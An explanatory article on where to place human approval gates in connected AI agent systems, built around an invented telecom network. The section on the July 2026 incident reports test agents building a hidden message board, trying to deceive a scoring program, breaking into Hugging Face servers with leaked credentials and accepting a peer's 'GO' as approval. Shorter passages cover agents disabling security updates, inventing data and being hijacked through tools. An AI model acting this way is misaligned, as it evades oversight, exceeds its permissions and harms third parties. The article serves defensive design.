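# Human approval gates between analysis and action in connected AI systems: speed against error containment

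## What an approval gate is and where it sits

An approval gate is a point in an AI system where a proposed action waits until a person, or a checker the operator has authorised, allows or refuses it. It sits after the system has worked out what to do and before anything outside the system changes. Operators put gates into systems that can reconfigure equipment, move money or delete records on their own, because mistakes in these actions are much harder to reverse than a wrong sentence on a screen. Organisations have long required one person to start a consequential action and another to approve it, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count this among the practices that carry over to AI.

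Software produces proposals in seconds or less, but a careful reader needs minutes, so an operator who sends every proposal to a person loses much of the speed that made the system worth buying. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh*, a design paper from a vendor of approval gates, that manual approval cannot keep up with every proposed action. Most of the design work is therefore deciding where the gate sits and which actions must stop there.

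### Agents and what connects them

An agent is software in which an AI model plans steps, uses tools and reacts to the results. Reid and colleagues describe its cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. The model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, plans the steps and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model for the next round. The model's output changes nothing until the harness carries it out, so a gate can make the harness stop and ask for approval first. A gate is useful because the agent chooses its steps as results come in, so its operator cannot list them all beforehand. An agent looking for a network fault, for example, may read a log, test a guess, drop it and try something else.

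Connected agents are agents whose outputs, messages, files or actions become inputs to other agents, networks or processes. A handoff occurs when one agent passes an output to the next. This can happen through a direct call or a message, or without direct communication, through a shared folder that one agent writes to and another reads. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for information on agent security, contrasts this with chatbots, where one system's output reaches another only if a person copies and pastes it. That person serves as a kind of approval gate that nobody had to design, and connecting the agents removes it.

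The running example is an invented company network. A diagnostic agent reads alarms and logs to find faults. A configuration agent uses the diagnosis to change the settings of the network equipment. Three further agents act on the result: one adjusts bills, one opens or closes access to systems, and one sends notices to customers. The configuration agent proposes 24 changes an hour, of which 1% are wrong, or roughly one wrong change every four hours. A wrong change costs $50,000, and each minute a change waits costs $5. These figures are also invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

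Parts of the example have real counterparts. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, in which agents detected an outage and moved critical network applications to healthy hardware. They also mention a Microsoft Azure agent for incident response that works across an organisation's infrastructure. The long chain into billing and customer notices is further from current practice. In their consultations with industry, which reflect mid-2026, they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Agents were more likely to interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code.

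### The line between analysis and action

Analysis means reading, diagnosing and proposing, without changing anything outside the agent's own workspace. An action changes, sends, deletes, pays for or grants something outside that workspace. The diagnostic agent performs analysis when it reads a router's log, and the configuration agent takes an action when it writes a new route to the router. Fatmi distinguishes the two by their consequences, since people can ignore or revise information, whereas execution commits the system to a new state.

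The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a similar boundary in its request for information. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, it asked only about agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". That wording is a little narrow for designing a gate. Sending a customer file to a stranger does harm even though it may leave no lasting change in any system, so sending belongs in the definition of an action.

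*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. At the middle of its three settings, an agent can read logs and events and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without approval. It needs approval to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The developers added the rule about other folders after trying the system out, because an agent that could write to a settings file without approval could change its own permissions. The workspace in which an agent can edit without approval should therefore exclude the files that control the agent.

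Web requests blur the line between analysis and action. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 tools that agents can call, sorts tools into perception, reasoning and action, and puts internet search under perception. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists network egress (traffic that leaves the organisation's network) alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records as a step that may need a person's approval. Each classification suits its purpose. A search brings information in, but the agent writes the query, which can contain a password or a customer's address. The guidance warns that a compromised agent could use its tools to smuggle data out this way. The cautious classification is the right one for an approval gate, so a request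 that carries text written by the agent out of the network counts as an action, even if its purpose is to read.

Tool labels alone will not settle such cases. In the same survey, an AI model sorted the tools, and 14 people who each checked 100 of them agreed with it 81% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be over whether a tool does perception or reasoning, which would not change whether its calls need approval. Even so, an operator who uses a one-word label to decide which calls skip the gate should expect some labels to be wrong.

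The other blurred case is a report that another agent executes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that passes a travel request to a booking agent in plain text. The text is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class, so the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Writing the request looked like analysis, but it led to a purchase. Likewise, "the fault is on port 14, disable it" is advice when an engineer reads it but becomes a command if the configuration agent carries it out unasked. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an agent's output may become the input of a mechanism that holds credentials, the keys, tokens or certificates that let an agent prove its identity and use a system.

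Whether an output is analysis or action therefore depends on what happens to it next. If something downstream will execute it with no further gate, it is already an action. In the network example, a gate between the configuration agent and the equipment lets the diagnostic agent read and propose as fast as it can.

### How a gate works, step by step

A gate runs through six steps: a proposed action, its classification, a wait, a decision, execution and a record.

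The proposal has to reach the gate in a form that someone can check. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness turns the model's free text into an explicit command and rejects it if it exceeds the agent's permissions. Fatmi converts each proposal to a standard form, so that two requests to send the same email count as the same action even if one lists its fields in a different order or has an extra empty field. Otherwise a rule could catch one version and miss the other.

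The next step is to classify the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that allow one, and any action that neither set covers goes to a person. Which rule an action falls under depends mostly on how much harm it can do and whether anyone can undo it.

In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, the software pauses when the agent tries to use a tool, saves the pending call with its details and the agent's rationale, and sends the user a request. The action waits and the session is preserved until the user answers, however long that takes. The design keeps these requests separate from the agent's own questions to the user. This separation is worth copying, because an engineer who tells the agent which router a customer's complaint refers to has not approved any change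 to that router.

An approval gate also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a choice of asking again, going ahead with a safe default or aborting, while in Fatmi's design a timeout never lets the action through. Refusal is easier to defend for most actions, but if the request to approve a correct repair expires overnight, the fault stays in place.

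A reviewer can approve or reject the proposal, correct it, or send the agent in another direction. For some actions, an automated checker (a model or a set of rules) can take the reviewer's place. The most important requirement at this step is that the approval covers the action that will actually run. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, trace how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then a tool call, and finally an operation with exact values. An engineer might approve "move traffic off the east router" and never see that the finished command specifies the west one. Wu and colleagues therefore place the check at the "execution boundary", the last point at which the system can deny the action before it has an outside effect.

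Taken literally, this could mean a prompt for every command, and a single router change may need a dozen commands. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that one approval can cover several calls, as long as each stays within the scope of the approved decision. The two positions are compatible if the agent lists all the commands before it asks for approval. The reviewer then approves the whole list once, and any command not on it needs new approval.

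Execution should be impossible without the decision. In Fatmi's prototype, the component that runs commands rejects any that lacks a signed approval for that exact command, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly got through. This was a vendor's test of its own product on one desktop machine. In the same tests, about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts in normal running went ahead without a valid approval, which Fatmi attributes to faults and malformed requests that the test set-up deliberately introduced. Wu and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whether every path to an effect passes through the boundary depends on how the operator deploys the system. If the configuration agent holds the routers' administrator password, it can bypass any gate.

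The last step is to make a record, which should hold the proposed action, the rules in force at the time, the decision and who made it, and the result. The automated steps are fast. Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds to standardise a proposal, check it against policy and log the outcome, and 95% of cases finished within 9.61 milliseconds. A production system would add some network delay, but when a person makes the decision, nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for them.

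### Approval before, review after, escalation on a signal

Approval before the action is one of three patterns of oversight that Zhou and colleagues find in deployed agents. With review after the action, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues or becomes final. With escalation, the agent runs on its own until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence, and then stops to ask.

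In the network example, there are 24 changes in an hour. If every change needs approval, all 24 wait. If people review changes afterwards, all 24 go live immediately, and the billing agent may act on a wrong one before anybody looks at it. Escalation holds back only the changes that set off a signal, so a wrong change that looks ordinary goes live without approval.

Review after an action can correct errors only to the extent that the action can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this pattern a soft gate, in which the agent proceeds and the user can reverse the step. Its example of sending an email is a poor one, because nobody can recall a message that a customer has read. A soft gate is also not an approval gate as defined above, because the action does not wait for approval. Escalation does make the action wait, but it depends on a reliable signal of when to escalate.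 One popular signal, the model's own confidence, is weak because the confidence that language models report is frequently inaccurate, as Reid and colleagues note. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends combining live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval at decision steps, and audit and reversal afterwards.

### What a gate should contain

The joint guidance describes three kinds of trouble that a gate has to contain. The most ordinary is a small error. For example, the diagnostic agent names the wrong port, the configuration agent disables it, and the billing, access and notice agents treat the outage as genuine. Agents can chain steps in ways that turn a small error into a serious incident. If a person refuses the change at the gate, the sequence stops before the port is disabled.

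Stolen credentials are a different problem, because the agent may have made no mistake. Keys are easiest to steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them badly. A thief who has one can act under the name of a trusted agent and leave logs that look legitimate. A gate helps if each action needs an approval as well as the key, but not if the thief can use the key to log in to the router directly.

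An agent can also work exactly as its operator set it up and still do something nobody expected. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause reboots. No one has broken in, and the agent is within its permissions. The configuration agent could do much the same if told to reduce the number of alarms, since it could do that by turning alarms off. A permission check would allow this because changing alarm settings is part of the agent's job. An engineer who reads "disable alarm, east router" before the alarm is turned off can refuse the change.

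## Tracing how far one wrong action can spread

The value of refusing an action at the approval gate depends on what that action would have set off. The reach of a wrong action is the number of systems or processes it affects, directly or through later steps. It spreads through a cascade, in which an agent accepts a wrong output and uses it to produce another wrong output, which the next agent accepts.

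In the wrong-port error from the company network, the fault was on port 15, but port 14 was disabled by mistake. At first the damage is one dead port. What happens next depends on which agents receive the result and what they can do with it, and an operator can work out most of that beforehand on paper.

### Drawing the map

You can trace how far a wrong action could spread by listing every agent, system, shared file and credential it directly affects, then everything those affect, until nothing further acts. For each handoff, you also note what the receiver compares the output with before it acts. A handoff is unchecked if the receiver compares the output only with what the sender supplied. A format check does not count, because "port 14, disabled" is well formed whether or not the change was right.

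For port 14, a first pass might look like this:

| Downstream of the change | What happens there | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | Credits the customers on port 14 for an outage | None |
| Access agent | Closes access to systems that depend on the port | None |
| Notice agent | Tells customers that equipment has failed | None |
| Shared status file | Lists port 14 as faulty; the diagnostic agent reads it in the next round | None |
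| Router administrator password | Gives its holder control of every router | Depends on the router's settings |

The status file creates a loop because the diagnostic agent finds port 14 down in its next round and may treat that as support for its first diagnosis. Without the file, the error would stop after passing through three agents.

The password belongs on the map, even though no output travels through it, because it determines how far the damage can spread. An agent that needs to change one port can use this password to change all of them, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent.

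Design documents will supply most of the map, but they will miss the folders, calendars and code through which agents connect by accident. For every place where one agent can write, the operator should therefore check whether another can read. Noting who could stop each step also helps. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no central authority. The network company can switch off its own billing agent, but not a customer's purchasing agent that reads the outage notice and moves an order to a rival supplier.

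### When the next agent accepts an error

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed planted errors through a chain of four agents that turned company filings into a financial report. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text. In their illustration, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer, which has no access to the filings, finds the argument coherent and approves it.

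The experiment used 346 such errors across 140 questions. With no checks between the agents, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, while checks at every handoff cut that share to 16.2%. The errors also became harder to catch as they passed from agent to agent. GPT-4o, instructed to flag suspicious claims without seeing the right answers, caught 72.0% of them in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's.

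Part of that fall may be due to errors dropping out of the text, because both rates are shares of all 346 errors and a dropped error would count as one that GPT-4o missed. The survival figure could be too low, since a check for wrong numbers can pass a report that has lost the number but kept the false conclusion. This is also a workshop paper about one kind of document. It is good evidence that errors get through unchecked handoffs, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in any other system.

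Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a shorter chain and found that later agents corrected more errors. A planner agent proposed an answer, an executor agent saw that answer and solved the problem, and a critic agent reviewed the result and could change it. The test used 673 multiple-choice questions: 263 from standardised exams, 283 on formal logic and 127 on programming. Barrak arranged three models (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro) in eight different line-ups and compared the answer at every stage with the correct one to count how often later agents corrected wrong answers or changed right answers to wrong ones.

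Planner error rates ran from 0.79% for Gemini on programming to 40.49% for GPT-4o on the exam questions. The later agents' repair rates look small by comparison, at 1.27% to 10.01% depending on the model and its role, and Barrak concludes that the planner's quality matters most. However, the repair rates are shares of all the questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly. The paper also labels them as totals over all experiments, but they match the counts for the exam questions alone.

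Converted back into counts, the results show that planners got 377 of 2,104 exam answers wrong. Later agents corrected 179 of these but changed 30 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 228 wrong, about two-fifths fewer than before. On the logic questions, planners made 478 errors, and the later stages removed only about a tenth of them.

The two studies probably differ because the receiving agents had different information. Barrak's executor and critic had the original question and could answer it again themselves, whereas the reviewer in the financial chain had only another agent's prose. The operator's map could therefore also record whether each receiving agent can access the original evidence. A billing agent that can read the alarm log might notice that port 14 never raised an alarm. It would be unwise to apply the studies' repair rates to the operator's system, because a multiple-choice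 question is far easier to redo than a network diagnosis and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Barrak also compared a bare handoff with a structured one, which validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. On the programming questions, an all-Claude line-up rose from 61.42% to 97.64% correct with the structured handoff. On the logic questions, most line-ups barely changed, and a few did slightly worse. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the median answer took 20 to 25 seconds in the heavier settings, compared with about 2 seconds in light ones.

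An error stored in memory can persist long after the task that produced it. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes a public experiment from 2025 in which four agents with separate computers and a shared group chat tried to organise a gathering in San Francisco. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent to look it up. That agent took the message as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, even though several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. One agent finally "rebuilt" the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

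The agents ran for two hours a day, so four days means about eight hours each, and the harm was wasted time. How the error lasted is more worrying. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, reproduces an operator's message about sign-ups that the agents thought they had lost. The operator said that one agent had probably made up the sign-ups and all of the agents had then recorded them in memory. Correcting an error in the group chat does not remove it from the four agents' separate memories.

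The summaries that agents write for later sessions make this worse. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a discrepancy within a session by checking its action log. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. An agent's saved memory is therefore also a handoff and needs its own line on the map.

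### When a compromised part inherits an agent's privileges

In the cases so far, each agent did its job using bad information. An attacker can reach just as far through a part of the system that seems unimportant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent in guidance they published in May 2026.

In the scenario, a company lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company grants the agent broad access to the finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. Then an attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges through it. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

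Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program with high privileges carries out a request for someone who lacks them. The agent already has access to the payment system, so an attacker can exploit it with a carefully worded request instead of breaking in. Downstream agents extend the damage because they accept approved payments from the procurement agent without rechecking them.

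A tool's reach is that of the agent that runs it, plus that of every agent that acts on that agent's output. In the network example, a small tool that tidies log lines for the configuration agent could end up changing any router, because the agent holds the administrator password. An operator who lists each tool by what it does would mark this one as harmless. Giving the agent narrower credentials would reduce the tool's reach.

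In a second hypothetical case in the guidance, harm spreads without any handoff. A customer-support agent uses another supplier's scheduling component, which the company has not reviewed properly, and an attacker compromises it. The agent still relies on permissions obtained at start-up, so the attacker can use account functions that should need fresh authorisation each time. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates their environments. A map of only messages and files would not show this route, so the operator should also record which agents share a machine or a network segment.

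Both scenarios show what is possible, but the Australian Signals Directorate gives no figures for how often such things happen, so an operator should not infer a probability from them.

### When an agent pursues its goal outside its scope

An incident in July 2026 involved borrowed credentials, a mistaken assumption that spread, and agents working well outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents, but all of them could install software packages from a shared internal store.

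OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the trouble started in May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the package store asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the store.

People at OpenAI saw parts of what was happening. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic disabled the store on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new work and restarted the tests on 7 July. The rebuild also erased the message board, before the people leading the response understood its significance.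 By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages in the store.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what came next. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Roughly 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Because of an oversight, many of them had tasks that nobody could solve. They had worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer, but they concluded from a published paper about the test that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scoring program, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

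That search led to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board, where every other agent could use them. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI noted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this had improved the agents' scores.

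The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI mainly emphasizes cheating by looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents mainly wanted information about the scoring program, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI also describes agents that kept going because of what they expected the scoring program to check, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

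Participation spread quickly. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI describes one agent that had stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed to go beyond its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. This may be the most useful detail for anyone designing a gate, because the agent waited for approval but accepted it from a peer with no authority to give it. A few agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

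Agents reached systems beyond OpenAI and Hugging Face, using a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as a relay and an account at another, unnamed service as storage. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

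These figures do not predict what would happen in an ordinary business system. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, including the automated review of actions that it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. In a later test, it found that its production set-up could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that those agents were often unreliable. The lesson about mapping still holds, because a diagram of the test would have shown the agents as separate boxes with no lines between them, and the package store would have looked like routine infrastructure.

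### A simple model of spread

A map shows where an error can go. A small calculation gives a feel for how fast the total can grow. Suppose each wrong output causes r further wrong outputs in the next round. Starting from one error, the total after n rounds is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

which equals (rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (r − 1) whenever r is not 1. With r = 1.5 and five rounds, the terms are 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 5.06 and 7.59, and they add up to 20.8. Small changes in r make a large difference:

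| r | Total after five rounds | If the rounds continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 1 | 6 | Grows by 1 each round |
| 1.5 | 20.8 | Grows faster each round |
| 2 | 63 | Doubles, roughly, each round |

A cascade fades out when r is below 1, and the total never exceeds 1 / (1 − r). If r is above 1, the total keeps growing for as long as the agents keep passing work on.

An operator can roughly estimate r from the map by multiplying the number of receivers at each step by the share of them that accept the error and act on it. Three receivers that accept it half the time give r = 1.5. In a single-file chain, r cannot exceed 1 unless an agent turns one error into several. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline was such a chain. In the version without checks, the share of planted errors present in the text fell from 96.8% after the first agent to 92.2%, 65.9% and finally 60.7%,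 an average r of about 0.86 per handoff. If every output had gone to three agents that passed on errors at the same rate, r would have been about 2.57, and five rounds would have produced around 180 wrong outputs. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that an operator should look first at the steps where one output goes to many receivers, because a gate placed before such a step lowers r where it is highest.

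The formula gives an average, and individual cases can differ widely from it. If each wrong output is equally likely to cause three more or none, the average is still r = 1.5. Half of all errors then stop immediately, while the other half lead to an average of about 41 wrong outputs over five rounds. An operator who has seen several errors stop quickly could easily conclude that the system is safe.

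The model also assumes there are always new receivers. The example network has five agents, so 20.8 wrong outputs must mean that some agents err several times, and the number of systems affected stays much lower, an effect called saturation. During the attack on Hugging Face, nearly all the agents already on the board had joined, so further growth had to come from new arrivals. Saturation limits how many systems an error reaches but not necessarily the harm it does, since a billing agent that has issued one wrong credit can issue many more.

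Agents built on the same model, or reading the same faulty file, can go wrong together without passing anything to each other. These shared failures violate another assumption, that trouble starts with one error and spreads. If all five agents in the network start with their own error, the total at r = 1.5 is about 104 instead of 20.8.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical failure of this kind in a system where planning, retrieval and execution agents hand tasks to one another. A small coordination flaw makes the agents replan repeatedly and pass along vague subtasks. The extra messages and tool calls strain shared computing resources, and parts of the system begin to fail. Some agents then fill the gaps with invented results, which others accept as true. In this weakened state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool. The tool feeds harmful instructions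 back into the system, a second agent is influenced by them, and sensitive data is exposed. A single value of r cannot describe this sequence, because the overload makes every agent less reliable at the same time.

Finally, the model has no term for repair, although later agents in Barrak's experiment removed a fair number of errors. An operator can allow for this by lowering r at handoffs where the receiver has the original evidence. This adjustment works only for errors that someone catches before acting on them, because a later correction cannot recall notices already sent to customers.

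## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An operator deciding whether an action needs a person's approval has to consider how far a wrong action would spread, how much harm it would do directly, how often the agent gets it wrong, and whether anyone can undo it. The operator can settle these questions in advance for each type of action, then choose one of three rules: deny it, allow it automatically, or hold it for a person's approval.

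### Scoring the actions

The procedure starts with a list of every type of action that each agent can take. Each type gets a score of low, medium or high on four properties:

- **Impact** is the harm that a wrong action does directly.
- **Likelihood of error** is the share of proposals of this type that turn out to be wrong. The score should go up if an outsider can write text that the agent relies on, such as a line in a log, because a good record with honest inputs says little about a deliberate attack.
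- **Difficulty of undoing** covers who can restore the previous state, how long that takes and what stays changed afterwards.
- **Reach** comes from the operator's map.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In connected systems, actions also need to be classified by reach. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) partly accounts for reach in its twelve classes of action. The last class, labelled "amplifying", covers creating sub-agents and granting credentials to other agents.

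The operator then applies these rules in order:

1. Deny the action if no agent should ever take it, whatever the reason.
2. Hold it if impact, difficulty of undoing or reach is high. Also hold it if the likelihood of error is high and the impact is medium.
3. Allow any other action on the list.
4. Hold any action that is not on the list.

For six actions in the company network, the result might look like this:

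| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Difficulty of undoing | Reach | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a router's log | Low | Low | Low | Low | Allow |
| Move traffic to a spare link for 30 minutes | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Allow |
| Disable a customer's port | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Hold |
| Send customers an outage notice | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Hold |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | High | Medium | Medium | High | Deny |
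| Change a firewall rule shared with a partner | High | Medium | High | High | Hold |

The scores are judgements about an invented company, and another operator could reasonably set some of them differently. The $50,000 cost of a wrong change in this example is an average, so each type of change needs its own estimate.

Disabling a port shows why the table needs a reach column. An engineer can turn the port back on in seconds, so without that column the agent could disable it without a person's approval. The billing, access and notice agents would then act on the result.

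Moving traffic needs no approval because the move reverses itself after half an hour. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, similarly lets a system block a suspicious source of traffic without asking, provided the block expires automatically. A named person sets the limits beforehand, and staff check a sample of the actions later. The framework is stricter about disconnecting a live machine from the network, which the system may do alone only if someone has tested the automatic restoration.

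A firewall filters the traffic that enters and leaves a network. When a firewall rule is shared with a partner, the company can restore the old version after a change, but it cannot undo what happened on the partner's side in the meantime. The operator may therefore want an engineer from each company to approve the change. A deny rule blocks an agent's request to widen its own permissions before it reaches a reviewer who might approve it. An administrator can still widen those permissions in the usual way.

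Under the rules above, a low score elsewhere never cancels a high score for impact, reach or difficulty of undoing. It could if the system added the scores together and held only actions above a certain total. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) examines the same problem where several gates check one action. Suppose each gate gives 1 if it passes the action and 0 if it rejects it. The system multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and lets the action through if the total reaches a threshold τ. If one gate rejects the action and the others pass it, the action still goes ahead whenever the other gates' weights add up to at least τ. With four equal weights of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.7, three passes give 0.75, so the action goes ahead despite the fourth gate's rejection. Besanson tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds with three gates. The worst combination let through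 48 of the 98 patterns of verdicts in which at least one gate had held the action.

### Grading how hard an action is to undo

Reversibility is the property that people most easily misjudge, because an undo button looks like proof. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | What happens if the action was a mistake | Suggested policy |
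|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

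An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions: the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or the person it acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Disabling port 14 meets the first two but fails the third once the notice agent has written to customers.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some undo procedures. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy wiped out that person's work in every case. An operator scoring an action should therefore ask what else may have changed by the time anyone notices the mistake.

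Ready-made marks are an unreliable substitute for this work. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own labels for 481 tools. Relying on the marks would have let 20 tools skip an approval that the labels required, and would have held 41 tools for approval when the labels did not require it. Their labels are drafts, though. When Sufi reviewed a sample, with an AI model suggesting most of the ratings, he matched the draft label for 75 of 148 tools and chose a stricter class for 67. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. Writing those assumptions next to each score would at least let the next reviewer see where their own assumptions differ.

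### The Five Eyes recommendations

The joint guidance comes from agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five countries. Its main recommendation on approval is that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs a person's approval and never delegate that decision to the agent. It also calls for a checkpoint wherever an error would have serious consequences, as with system resets, network egress and record deletions.

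The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. It illustrates the risk with a hypothetical scenario in which a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. In the network example, deleting logs would be a seventh row in the table, with the rule "hold".

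The guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but agents built on the same model can miss the same errors, so three approvals may be little more reliable than one. Automated approval deserves its own accuracy test before an operator relies on it.

All of this is advisory. The agencies present the document as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for its use. It could still influence the security requirements that the US Department of Defense is drawing up for the AI it buys, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

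The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this means the agent would never get a tool that could change the shared firewall rule, so no approval gate would be needed. An operator should consider withholding the tool before building an approval process for a rare and dangerous action.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use, through measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

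Article 14 has one specific approval rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not list other actions that need prior approval, and it has no equivalent of the checkpoints for resets or deletions. For other systems, a gate is one way to meet the general duty, and it is hard to see another way when an action is irreversible.

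These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because an annex to the Act lists their use. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. A network operator would first have to establish whether its agents count as high-risk.

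### When harmless steps combine

The table's weakness is that it scores each action as if nothing had happened before it. Suppose the traffic from any one link would fill 60% of the spare link. The configuration agent moves the east link's traffic to the spare link. Ten minutes later, during another task, it does the same with the west link's traffic. The spare link must then carry 120% of its capacity and fails, although the table allowed both moves.

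*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G network and keeps lowering the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes the local checks, but together they make the network miss its required recovery time.

Data can leak in the same way. A company may let an agent both read customer records and send email. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that if the agent reads the records and then emails an outside address, the two steps together may be a breach that a reviewer would miss by judging each step alone.

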